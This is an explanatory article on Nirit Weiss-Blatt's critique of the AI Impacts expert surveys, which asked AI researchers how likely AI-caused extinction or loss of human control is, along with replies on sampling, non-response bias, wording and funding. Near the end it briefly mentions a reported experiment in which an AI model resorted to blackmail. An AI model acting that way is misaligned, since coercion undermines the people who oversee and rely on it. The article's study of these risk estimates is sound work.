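# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's critique of the AI Impacts surveys on AI risk, and the replies

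## The surveys and what Weiss-Blatt wrote about them

In the spring of 2023, opinion pieces, interviews and a widely shared video claimed that half of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The figure came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the survey among researchers who have recently published in leading AI venues. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, examined the survey's data that April and called the claim false. She also thought the survey was unreliable. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and the survey, has since replied to most of the objections.

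Weiss-Blatt holds a PhD and wrote *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, a book about the "techlash", when the press and the public turned against the big technology companies in the late 2010s. She contributes to Techdirt, a blog on technology and policy, and writes a newsletter called AI Panic. She usually writes about how the media cover technology. She came to the survey through a video that cited it.

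### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts researchers and outside collaborators ran the first ESPAI in 2016. Grace repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. For the 2022 round (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), the group listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and split the list at random with another team running its own survey. It contacted about 4,271 people from its half. Between June and August it received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

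The 2023 round was much bigger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) collected about 21,800 names from the 2022 publications of six venues, which were NeurIPS and ICML again, plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but about 1,600 of the addresses did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded. Before the main mailing, the team tested the effect of payment on two groups, each 5% of the list, offering one group $50 (or an equal donation to charity) and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They kept the invitations vague about the topic to avoid attracting people with strong views on it.

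AI Impacts did not put every question to every respondent in either year. It had far more questions than anyone would be willing to answer, so it put most of them to randomly chosen parts of the sample. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025, says that most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. A small number of answers to a question therefore does not necessarily mean that people refused to answer it, and much of the dispute depends on this point.

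The general outcome question is the broadest of the four that matter here. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

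The other three are more direct, and AI Impacts left the assumption about HLMI out of them:

- The extinction question asks what probability the respondent puts on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The loss-of-control question asks about the same outcome, but names as its cause "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
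- The 100-year question, new in 2023, is the extinction question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

In 2022, only some respondents received one of the direct questions. In 2023, AI Impacts asked everyone the general outcome question and then, at the end of the survey, one of the three direct questions. About half got the extinction question, and about a quarter got each of the other two.

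| Question | 2022: median (answers) | 2023: median (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| General outcome: "extremely bad" | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) |
| Extinction | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
| Loss of control | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
| 100-year | not asked | 5% (655) |

A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more, but it shows little about how widely their answers varied. On the general outcome question in 2022, answers varied widely: a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance, while 48% gave it at least 10%. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the later journal paper, reports a mean of 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023 for the extinction question.

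The phrase "half of AI researchers" could be based on either of two 2022 results. One is the 48% just mentioned, out of 559 people. The other is the median answer of 10% on the loss-of-control question, which means that at least half of 162 people gave 10% or more. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% fell to 38% on the general outcome question. On that year's direct questions, it was 47% for extinction, 51% for loss of control and 41% for the 100-year question. Of the same researchers, 68% thought good outcomes of HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

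The median probability that AI would end or permanently disempower humanity was twice as high when the question specified losing control of AI as the cause. Losing control is only one of the ways this could happen, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be due to noise or to the tendency to find a more specific story more believable. The same gap appeared in 2023 with several times as many answers, which makes noise the weaker explanation.

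The results of the 2024 survey appear to be unpublished as of early December 2026, so the 2023 survey is the latest with figures anyone can check. In July 2025 a forum user, AlexChalk (2025), asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace answered that the 2024 results should be out soon. In October she wrote in the FAQ that they were "coming soon". As of May 2026, the AI Impacts blog had published nothing newer than that FAQ. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the extinction question to 241 language models, still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 as its human comparison.

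### Weiss-Blatt's texts, 2023 to 2026

Weiss-Blatt's first long article that spring, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, does not discuss the survey. In the article, which was published in Techdirt and which she announced on her blog on 14 April 2023, she accused Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, of using fear to market his company's products. She was harsher about Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because in her view panic was their only product. She also criticized an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, which had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. She wrote that the letter used rhetorical questions in place of evidence.

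She discussed the survey a week later, in a thread on 21 April, and within days published the full version in Techdirt as *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Her blog post *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business* (2023) announced it on 26 April as a "detailed breakdown" of both the video and the survey. The survey comes up three times in the video, *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin that Harris had started to circulate on 13 April. AI Impacts had put the anonymised answers online, and Weiss-Blatt used them to count how many people had answered each of the two extinction questions. She printed the wording of both, went through the group's funders and the backgrounds of its staff, and called on the *New York Times* and *Time* to correct opinion pieces that had repeated the figure.

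She also quoted Grace's answer to a podcast interviewer who had asked whether the results deserve any attention, given how much the answers shift with the framing of a question and with the continent where respondents studied. Grace replied that things can be "very noisy" and still provide some good evidence when averaged together. Weiss-Blatt commented, "Good evidence? Not really."

Some of the article needs correcting or updating. She wrote that AI Impacts had contacted "attendees" of the two conferences, but it had contacted people who had published papers there, a narrower and more expert group. She left out the general outcome question, which had more than three times as many answers as either of the questions she discussed. She also treated the lack of a peer-reviewed publication as a sign of poor work. There was none in April 2023, but in October 2025 the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence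 Research* published the paper by Grace and colleagues, which covers both the 2022 and 2023 answers.

She has published much less on the 2023 survey. Her year-end review for Techdirt, *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, did not mention it. The review came out in December 2023, after AI Impacts had collected the survey answers but before it released them. It traced the money, about half a billion dollars by her count, that organisations in effective altruism had put into work on extinction risk from AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and part of it regards AI as a leading threat to humanity.

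The preprint with the 2023 results appeared in January 2024, and reporters asked Weiss-Blatt about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives several researchers' objections to the new survey and quotes her on effective altruism. She said its reputation was "deteriorating" and more people were having second thoughts about letting it set the agenda for AI regulation. The article does not quote her on the new sample, the new question or the numbers.

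Her later work focuses on the movement and its politics. According to the summary in Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, her two long newsletter pieces titled "The AI Panic Campaign" are about AI safety groups that test which messages alarm the public most. In April 2024 she argued on Techdirt that effective altruism had cared about AI extinction from the start and had used global poverty as its public face. That December she reviewed the year and argued that the panic had peaked and then provoked a backlash, with California's vetoed AI safety bill as a chief example. A year later she wrote about a co-founder of the activist group Stop AI whose threats had led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices.

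The most recent of these articles, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), reviews a documentary that its producers say grew out of *The AI Dilemma*. Weiss-Blatt fact-checks three of the film's claims, none of which is about the survey. They concern an experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail, how little regulation AI faces, and the water that data centres use. The survey is also not the subject of any of the five newsletter issues at the top of Reletter's *AI PANIC* listing in June 2026.

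The two sides are partly talking about different surveys. Weiss-Blatt's detailed case is against the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents. Grace wrote her fullest reply, the AI Impacts FAQ, about the 2023 round and added that the other rounds were very similar. That is true of most of the questions, but the number of people who received the extinction questions is among the things that changed most, so a defence of the 2023 figures does not automatically cover the figure Harris quoted.

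Weiss-Blatt makes four main claims. The first is that too few people answered the two extinction questions (149 and 162 out of 738), in a field that she puts at hundreds of thousands of researchers. The second is that the wording was too vague for the answers to mean much, since it didn't specify what "disempowerment" of the species would involve or by when it might happen. The third is that AI Impacts got its money and much of its staff from circles already convinced that AI might destroy humanity, which in her view biased the survey from the outset. The fourth is that advocates such as Harris and Max Tegmark, with support from newspapers, passed off the answers of 81 people as the opinion of half of all AI researchers.

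## Whether enough researchers answered, and which ones

Weiss-Blatt argues in her Techdirt article, under the heading "The Small Sample Size", that too few people answered the extinction question and the loss-of-control question in 2022. The first got 149 answers and the second 162, which is 20% and 22% of the respondents, and about 3.5% and 3.8% of the people AI Impacts contacted. She also points to the 17% response rate and notes that some respondents were students.

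A researcher can be missing from these counts because AI Impacts didn't show them the question, because they quit before reaching it, or because they never started the survey. Weiss-Blatt doesn't distinguish between these reasons. If AI Impacts leaves people out at random, the result is only less precise, but if people quit or stay away because of their opinions, the result is biased, and a bigger sample doesn't correct that.

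| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responded | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Finished the survey | 536 (73% of respondents) | 2,650 (95%) |
| Answered the general outcome question | 559 (76%) | 2,704 (97%) |

### People who never saw the question

Weiss-Blatt's article mentions that AI Impacts put the extinction questions to only some respondents. AI Impacts explains at length in its FAQ that the low counts do not come from people skipping questions, but Weiss-Blatt had not assumed that they did. Grace and colleagues report that more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

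The survey assigned questions at random, so the 162 people should differ from the other respondents only by chance. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For half of 162 people, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/162), or about 8 percentage points. So if half of the 162 gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the share among all respondents probably lay between 42% and 58%. For the 661 people who answered the same question in 2023, the margin is just under 4 points.

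A random sample of 162 is almost as precise for a field of 300,000 researchers as for one of 4,000, and the usual formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the field. The size still matters because AI Impacts drew its sample from researchers who had published at certain venues, not from the whole field.

The small counts are a good reason not to treat "half" as exact for 2022, but they don't suggest that it is too high. The margin of error for the general outcome question that year was about 4 points.

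### People who quit partway

In the FAQ, Grace answers the worry about dropouts with a flat "No". The 2023 completion rate of 95% supports her. She also works through a pessimistic case, in which the people who quit were the least concerned 5% of respondents and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the direct question about extinction. The true medians for the general outcome question and the direct questions would then be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, both of which are still 5%.

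This defence does not apply to 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents did not finish the survey. If unconcerned people were more likely to give up, the published 2022 figures are too high. The published counts can be used to calculate a worst case for that year too, although AI Impacts did not do the calculation that follows.

Of the 738 respondents, 179 did not answer the general outcome question. Among the 559 who did, about 268 (48%) gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. If all 179 would have given it less than 10%, the share drops to 268 out of 738, or 36%. If all of them would have given it 10% or more, the share rises to 61%. In the first case, the median could fall as low as the answer now at the 34th percentile, which is above zero, because only a quarter of people answered 0%, and no higher than the published median of 5%. If people dropped out of the loss-of-control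 question at the same rate as the survey as a whole, and all of them would have answered below 10%, the reported "half" becomes about 36%.

The truth is probably between the two extremes, since people abandon surveys for many reasons. But the share giving at least 10% on the general outcome question fell by ten points between 2022 and 2023, which fits the pessimistic case and is too much to attribute to chance. One might have expected a rise, since ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about AI safety came out during that year. The share would have fallen if unconcerned people quit the survey in 2022 but finished it in 2023. The same change in who finished should also have lowered the share giving at least 10% on the loss-of-control question, which stayed at about half. But with only 162 answers in 2022, noise could hide a moderate fall. So dropout may have raised the 2022 figures somewhat,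 and the totals alone can't rule that out.

### People who never answered

By far the largest group gave no answers. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who don't respond hold different views from those who do.

In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace replies in the FAQ that people could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, and that only the third page mentions extinction.

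Even if all 492 left because they found the idea absurd, the effect would be limited. If they and the few respondents who did not answer the general outcome question had all given the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving it at least 10% would fall from 38% to 31%, and the median would fall to just under 5%.

About 15,000 more people never opened the survey, and including them makes the possible range too wide to be useful. The share of everyone contacted who would say 10% or more could be anywhere from 6%, if everyone who gave no answer would have said less than 10%, to 91%, if they all would have said 10% or more.

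The wide range explains why some people dismiss any survey with a response rate this low. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the new results in January 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. A commenter called lilly objected that many AI researchers are not worried about AI and may not have opened the survey. With a response rate of 15%, lilly wrote, "you really cannot rule this out". The commenter added that medical journals often refuse surveys with low response rates: *JAMA* asks for more than 60% and the *BMJ* for more than 65%.

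Grace and colleagues defend the response rate as normal. They cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median of 26% across 199 surveys and rates of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace adds in the FAQ that a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had a response rate of 4%. The comparison with very large mailings helps the 2023 survey more than the 2022 one, which went to about 4,300 people. A normal response rate does not protect a survey against bias, because other surveys with similar rates have the same problem.

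Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked lilly how large the bias might be. He estimated that if people concerned about the risk were three times as likely to respond as people who were not, an observed share of 40% would correspond to a true share of about 20%. The true share is s / (s + r(1 − s)), where s is the observed share and r is how many times as likely concerned people are to respond. With s at 0.4 and r at 3, that is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.8), or about 18%. If concerned people are twice as likely to respond, the true share is 25%, and if they are one and a half times as likely, it is about 31%.

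Christiano thought a threefold difference implausible, and even a twofold one would surprise him. The invitation described the topic as progress in AI, so he saw no obvious reason why opinions about risk would affect so strongly who took part. The largest differences the team had measured between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5-fold. He would have guessed that an observed 40% might really be 30% or 50%. Lilly still did not want to conclude much from a survey with so few responses.

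The same formula shows that some of the survey's findings hold up under much more response bias than others. Even in Christiano's threefold case, a sizeable minority of researchers would still see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The 5% median is less robust. On the general outcome question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If those people were only about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, the true median would be below 5%. If worried researchers were even slightly more likely to respond in 2022, the true share behind that year's claim about "half" of researchers would be under 50%.

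### How AI Impacts tested for bias

A lot therefore depends on whether worried researchers were likelier to respond, and the 2023 survey provides only indirect evidence on this. The invitation gave the subject only as "the future of AI progress", but it included some of the authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more. The $50 payment, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes by the team's estimate, gave people a reason to respond that was unrelated to their views.

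AI Impacts also used public information about people's careers to compare a random sample of 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Most of these differences seem to have little effect on the answers about risk. The median on the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either group. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America, so having too few Asian-educated respondents would make the overall figures too low.

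This comparison cannot detect differences of opinion between people with similar careers. If the worried academics answered and the unworried ones didn't, the sample could match the population on every trait AI Impacts looked up and still be biased.

Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take the survey, and says that a few wrote to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But AI Impacts also asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose "a great deal", an option that described the subject as a particular interest. If nearly everyone who works on AI safety would choose that option, they make up at most about a tenth of respondents.

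She then looked only at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", which at most meant that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median on the extinction questions was also 5%. People who have barely thought about AI risk probably wouldn't take a survey because of it, so this is good evidence that the median is not being driven by people who are already very worried. It is weaker evidence about the effect of missing skeptics, who may avoid the survey because they think the whole subject is nonsense.

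In 2024, Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they were not taking part. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 did. Two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, including that "long-term" risks get attention at the expense of present problems. Twelve people are far too few to settle how often opinion explains a refusal. Grace takes their answers as a hint that it might explain something like 10% of refusals, though she doubts the share is that high.

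Others have found non-respondents just as hard to reach. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which first appeared in 2016, describes a survey by Müller and Bostrom on when machines would match humans. One invited expert refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by personal email, and got three replies. Those replies gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level machines later than respondents did, but Müller and Bostrom admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

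*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example of strong self-selection. It put an adapted version of the extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to spend time on AI risk, but they also differed from the researchers in profession, in the exact question they received and in the date, so the gap doesn't measure self-selection alone. It does suggest why the vague invitation to the researchers mattered.

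A direct test would be to try much harder to get answers from a small random group of non-respondents, then compare them with the other respondents' answers. Lilly proposed something close to this, inviting about 4,000 people and offering them $100 each. Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. In the FAQ, Grace now says her team could still pay some people much more than $50.

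A large bias looks unlikely for 2023, though one big enough to move the median slightly below 5% is possible. The 2022 survey is harder to defend, because respondents were compared with non-respondents only in 2023. Grace sent the 2022 invitations under various logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and got similar response rates of 8–9% before reminders. But she says this was not a careful experiment, and similar rates do not prove that the same kinds of people responded. The 2016 and 2023 surveys provide better support. The 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate, when few researchers had heard of AI Impacts, and found the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used in 2022, held much the same opinions as everyone else in the larger sample.

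Christiano thought most respondents had not considered the subject very seriously, and he saw this as a bigger complication than bias. A perfect response rate would not change it. He also noted that non-response affects comparisons less, such as which risks researchers take more seriously or how their views change over time.

### Who was on the list

Weiss-Blatt's remark about students is correct. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published papers, whatever their rank, and respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years. Still, a student with a paper at NeurIPS is doing the research the survey is about, so "AI researcher" is a reasonable description.

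The objection would matter more if junior researchers were much more worried than senior ones, but worry varied little with citations. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56% of those with over 10,000. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. The share fell more with time in the field, though, to 51% among people with at least ten years' experience and 48% among those with at least twenty. A sample with more veterans would probably have looked slightly less worried.

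Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had again left the leading conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES, off its list in 2023. She ignored her own invitation to the survey, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that those who reply are more junior, with less email or a stronger wish to be heard. Highly cited authors did respond at a lower rate, which fits her guess.

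Her point about the conferences is right for both years, and stronger for 2022, when the list was narrower. People who study the harms AI is doing now are an obvious group to ask about its dangers, and some of them think that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. It is uncertain whether including them would change the medians. Researchers from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions, but those venues publish mostly technical work, so this is weak evidence of how ethics researchers would have answered.

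## Whether the wording and the funders pushed the figures up

Weiss-Blatt complained in her Techdirt article that the questions about extinction and loss of control were full of vague phrases. She put "(?!)" after "disempowerment of the human species" and pointed out that neither question had a time limit. She also rejected Grace's remark on a podcast that noisy answers can still be good evidence on average.

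Averaging partly cancels out the errors when some researchers guess too high and others too low. But if the wording pushes everybody in the same direction, neither averaging nor a bigger sample corrects for it. So it matters how far the answers shift when the wording changes, and AI Impacts has tried several wordings.

### Vague words and hidden assumptions

"Permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean that machines hold humans captive, or that humans have simply let machines make all the important decisions. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team chose the broad wording because it is interested in any outcome that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% stands for literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in written comments, and AI researchers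 often seem more concerned about other things. She adds that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. None of the four questions is about extinction alone, so Weiss-Blatt's complaint about the word holds.

The missing time limit matters less. Respondents in 2022 could have been thinking of the next thousand years, but AI Impacts tested this in 2023 by adding the 100-year question. The median was still 5%. With the limit, 41% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 47% without it. That 6-point difference is larger than its margin of error, which is just under 5 points, so the limit probably lowers the answers a little.

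The median answer was 10% on the loss-of-control question and 5% on the extinction question. This ordering is illogical and harder to explain, but the medians exaggerate the gap. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more. In 2023, 47% gave 10% or more on the extinction question and 51% did on the loss-of-control question, a difference that chance alone could produce. The gap went the same way in both years, so it is probably real, but it is a small shift near the middle of the distribution.

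Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. He also thought the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. He is right that two people who both answered 5% may have imagined quite different events, but it doesn't follow that vagueness raised the figures. The loss-of-control question at least names a cause, and it got the higher answers. But a question that described a whole scenario might get lower answers, because respondents would notice everything that has to go wrong first.

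Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, objected that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement over a similar idea, artificial general intelligence. In the University College London survey it describes, 51% of AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed.

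His objection applies to the general outcome question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. The survey records 10%, although the researcher puts the overall chance of HLMI leading to such an outcome at 5%. But the three direct questions don't include the assumption that HLMI will exist, and their medians are no lower. In 2023 they always came after the general outcome question, so some respondents may still have been assuming that HLMI would exist.

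### Percentages and very small odds

On other topics, the form of the question made a large difference. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take until HLMI had a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods. Answers to the first version put the 50% point 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. When the team asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Some changes had no clear effect. For example, respondents' views on how much society should prioritise safety research stayed about the same when the team added bias in AI systems to a list of examples of that research.

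Grace's main defence is that AI Impacts deliberately asked about catastrophe in several ways, and that the 2023 medians were 5% for three wordings and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that small changes of wording don't matter much. It is weaker evidence about larger changes, because all four questions ask for percentages, the three direct ones share the same long phrase about extinction and disempowerment, and the general outcome question also gives extinction as its example.

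Asking for percentages may affect the answers more than the phrasing of the question does. Karger and colleagues, who published a large study of existential-risk forecasts in 2023, asked college graduates about the risk from AI in different ways. Some first saw examples of small odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates asked for percentages. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

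Grace doubts that this undermines her results. She argues in the FAQ that someone who thinks the risk is tiny but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and has no reason to type 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which they would hardly do if they meant tiny odds. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. AI researchers are also more used to numbers than the general public.

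Her point about whole numbers applies to people who round up a tiny probability, but not to people who have no settled number and take their cue from the format, which is the more worrying reading of the experiment. Against that, she notes that people who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have probably come across other small risks, give similar or higher numbers. Their median on the direct questions was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But people may think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Giving half of a future ESPAI sample the lightning example and the "1 in X" format would show whether AI researchers react the same way.

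The order of the questions could also matter. Grace points out that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before the survey mentioned extinction, which makes it harder to argue that the survey primed everyone to think about extinction. AI Impacts chose this half at random, so anyone with the data can check whether seeing those harms first changed the later answers, but Grace doesn't give that comparison in the FAQ.

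Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and Grace doesn't claim that they were. She calls the answers rough estimates and says they are useful mainly because they disprove the idea that nobody working in AI is worried. The answers can still show that if framing had quite large effects on them, but 5% then can't be treated as a measurement of the danger.

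### What other surveys found

Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar question in 2019, and 524 people took part. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. ESPAI found 5% among authors from the same conferences in both 2016 and 2022, so if opinion had shifted by 2019, it had shifted back three years later. The wording is a likelier explanation, because Zhang's team had changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI, though different people may also have responded. Two members of the team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had helped write the paper on the 2016 ESPAI, so the two surveys did not come from opposing sides of the debate over AI risk.

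Karger and colleagues also asked specialists about extinction alone by 2100. The AI experts gave a median of 3%, but there were so few of them that the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 10%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. A 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. These results still show concern, but the two medians from AI specialists are below ESPAI's 5%.

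The University College London survey looks like a much bigger challenge. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 11% about malicious use, 10% about misuse, 9% about misinformation and 7% about jobs. They also criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future, and say that asking them for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of seeing risk.

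Asking people what worries them most is different from asking how likely they think an event is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance expects it not to happen, and can sensibly worry more about misinformation that is already spreading. People can also give a 5% chance to any number of disasters while naming only one as their greatest worry. Every researcher could therefore put extinction at 5% without any of them naming it first.

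ESPAI's results support this reading. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh by the share choosing "extreme". Similar questions in the two surveys therefore produce a similar ranking. The list of scenarios also weakens the complaint that ESPAI leaves no room for other risks.

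The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. That category received 4% of the answers. Adding it to existential risk, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears gives at most 12%, since one answer could belong to several categories. Even on this broader count, extinction is the main worry of a minority.

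The University College London team also reports a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace gives 4%. The team counts everyone who started the survey, whereas her figure matches the 4,260 people in the final dataset. The team did not pay respondents, and it acknowledges that its survey had its own problem with self-selection.

### Who paid, and what they believed

Weiss-Blatt also looks at who funded AI Impacts. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and managed money on the group's behalf. She lists the other funders as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Effective Altruism Funds and Fathom Radiant, a computer hardware company. The Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had supported the group earlier.

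She also found that the FTX Future Fund, backed by the crypto executive Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged up to $250,000 in June 2022 for a rerun of the 2016 survey. AI Impacts first thanked the fund for paying for the project. After FTX went bankrupt, AI Impacts changed the acknowledgment to thank the fund for "encouraging" the project, and explained that the money had not come as expected.

Among the researchers, Grace had worked at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and had written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity (!!)". Zach Stein-Perlman called himself an aspiring effective altruist, and Ben Weinstein-Raun had worked at MIRI for years.

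The published paper supports Weiss-Blatt's account of the funding. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as their funders, and she listed both in her Techdirt review of 2023 among the main sources of money for work on extinction risk. Grace and colleagues also thank Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, two co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, among several dozen people who helped with the research. Tegmark is one of the advocates whose use of the 2022 figure Weiss-Blatt attacked.

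Grace replies that she has little reason to please funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of what she raised for the survey went to respondents, and she writes that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing one bias and then feel obliged to the donors to reintroduce it. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that donors bought a result, but a weaker one to Weiss-Blatt's main concern, the convictions that donors and researchers share. Donors who fear AI don't need to pressure researchers if they choose to fund ones who already think the question is important.

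AI Impacts invited authors from fixed lists of venues, so people's convictions could hardly affect who was invited. The names on the invitation could still have made sympathetic people more likely to respond, but Grace informally tested different logos in 2022 and found no sign of this.

The analysis is easier to check. The team preregistered the 2023 survey, filing its plans for the survey and the analysis in advance so that it couldn't quietly pick a more striking method afterwards. The anonymised answers are public for both years, so anyone can work out a median from them, and Weiss-Blatt used the 2022 file herself. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents a second analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with code that others can run and change. His analysis covers when AI will reach various milestones, so it shows that others can reuse the data more than it checks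 the extinction figures. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds. Its website now announces results from the 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

AI Impacts' own beliefs about AI risk could have influenced the surveys most through the choice of questions. People who think extinction is a serious possibility are more likely to ask about it, and preregistration doesn't prevent that. AI Impacts did test new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, and it has kept almost all of the wording the same from round to round, so it can't change a question whenever it dislikes the answers. It has also published answers that don't support an alarmist view. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Only 5% said that much slower progress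 would make them most optimistic.

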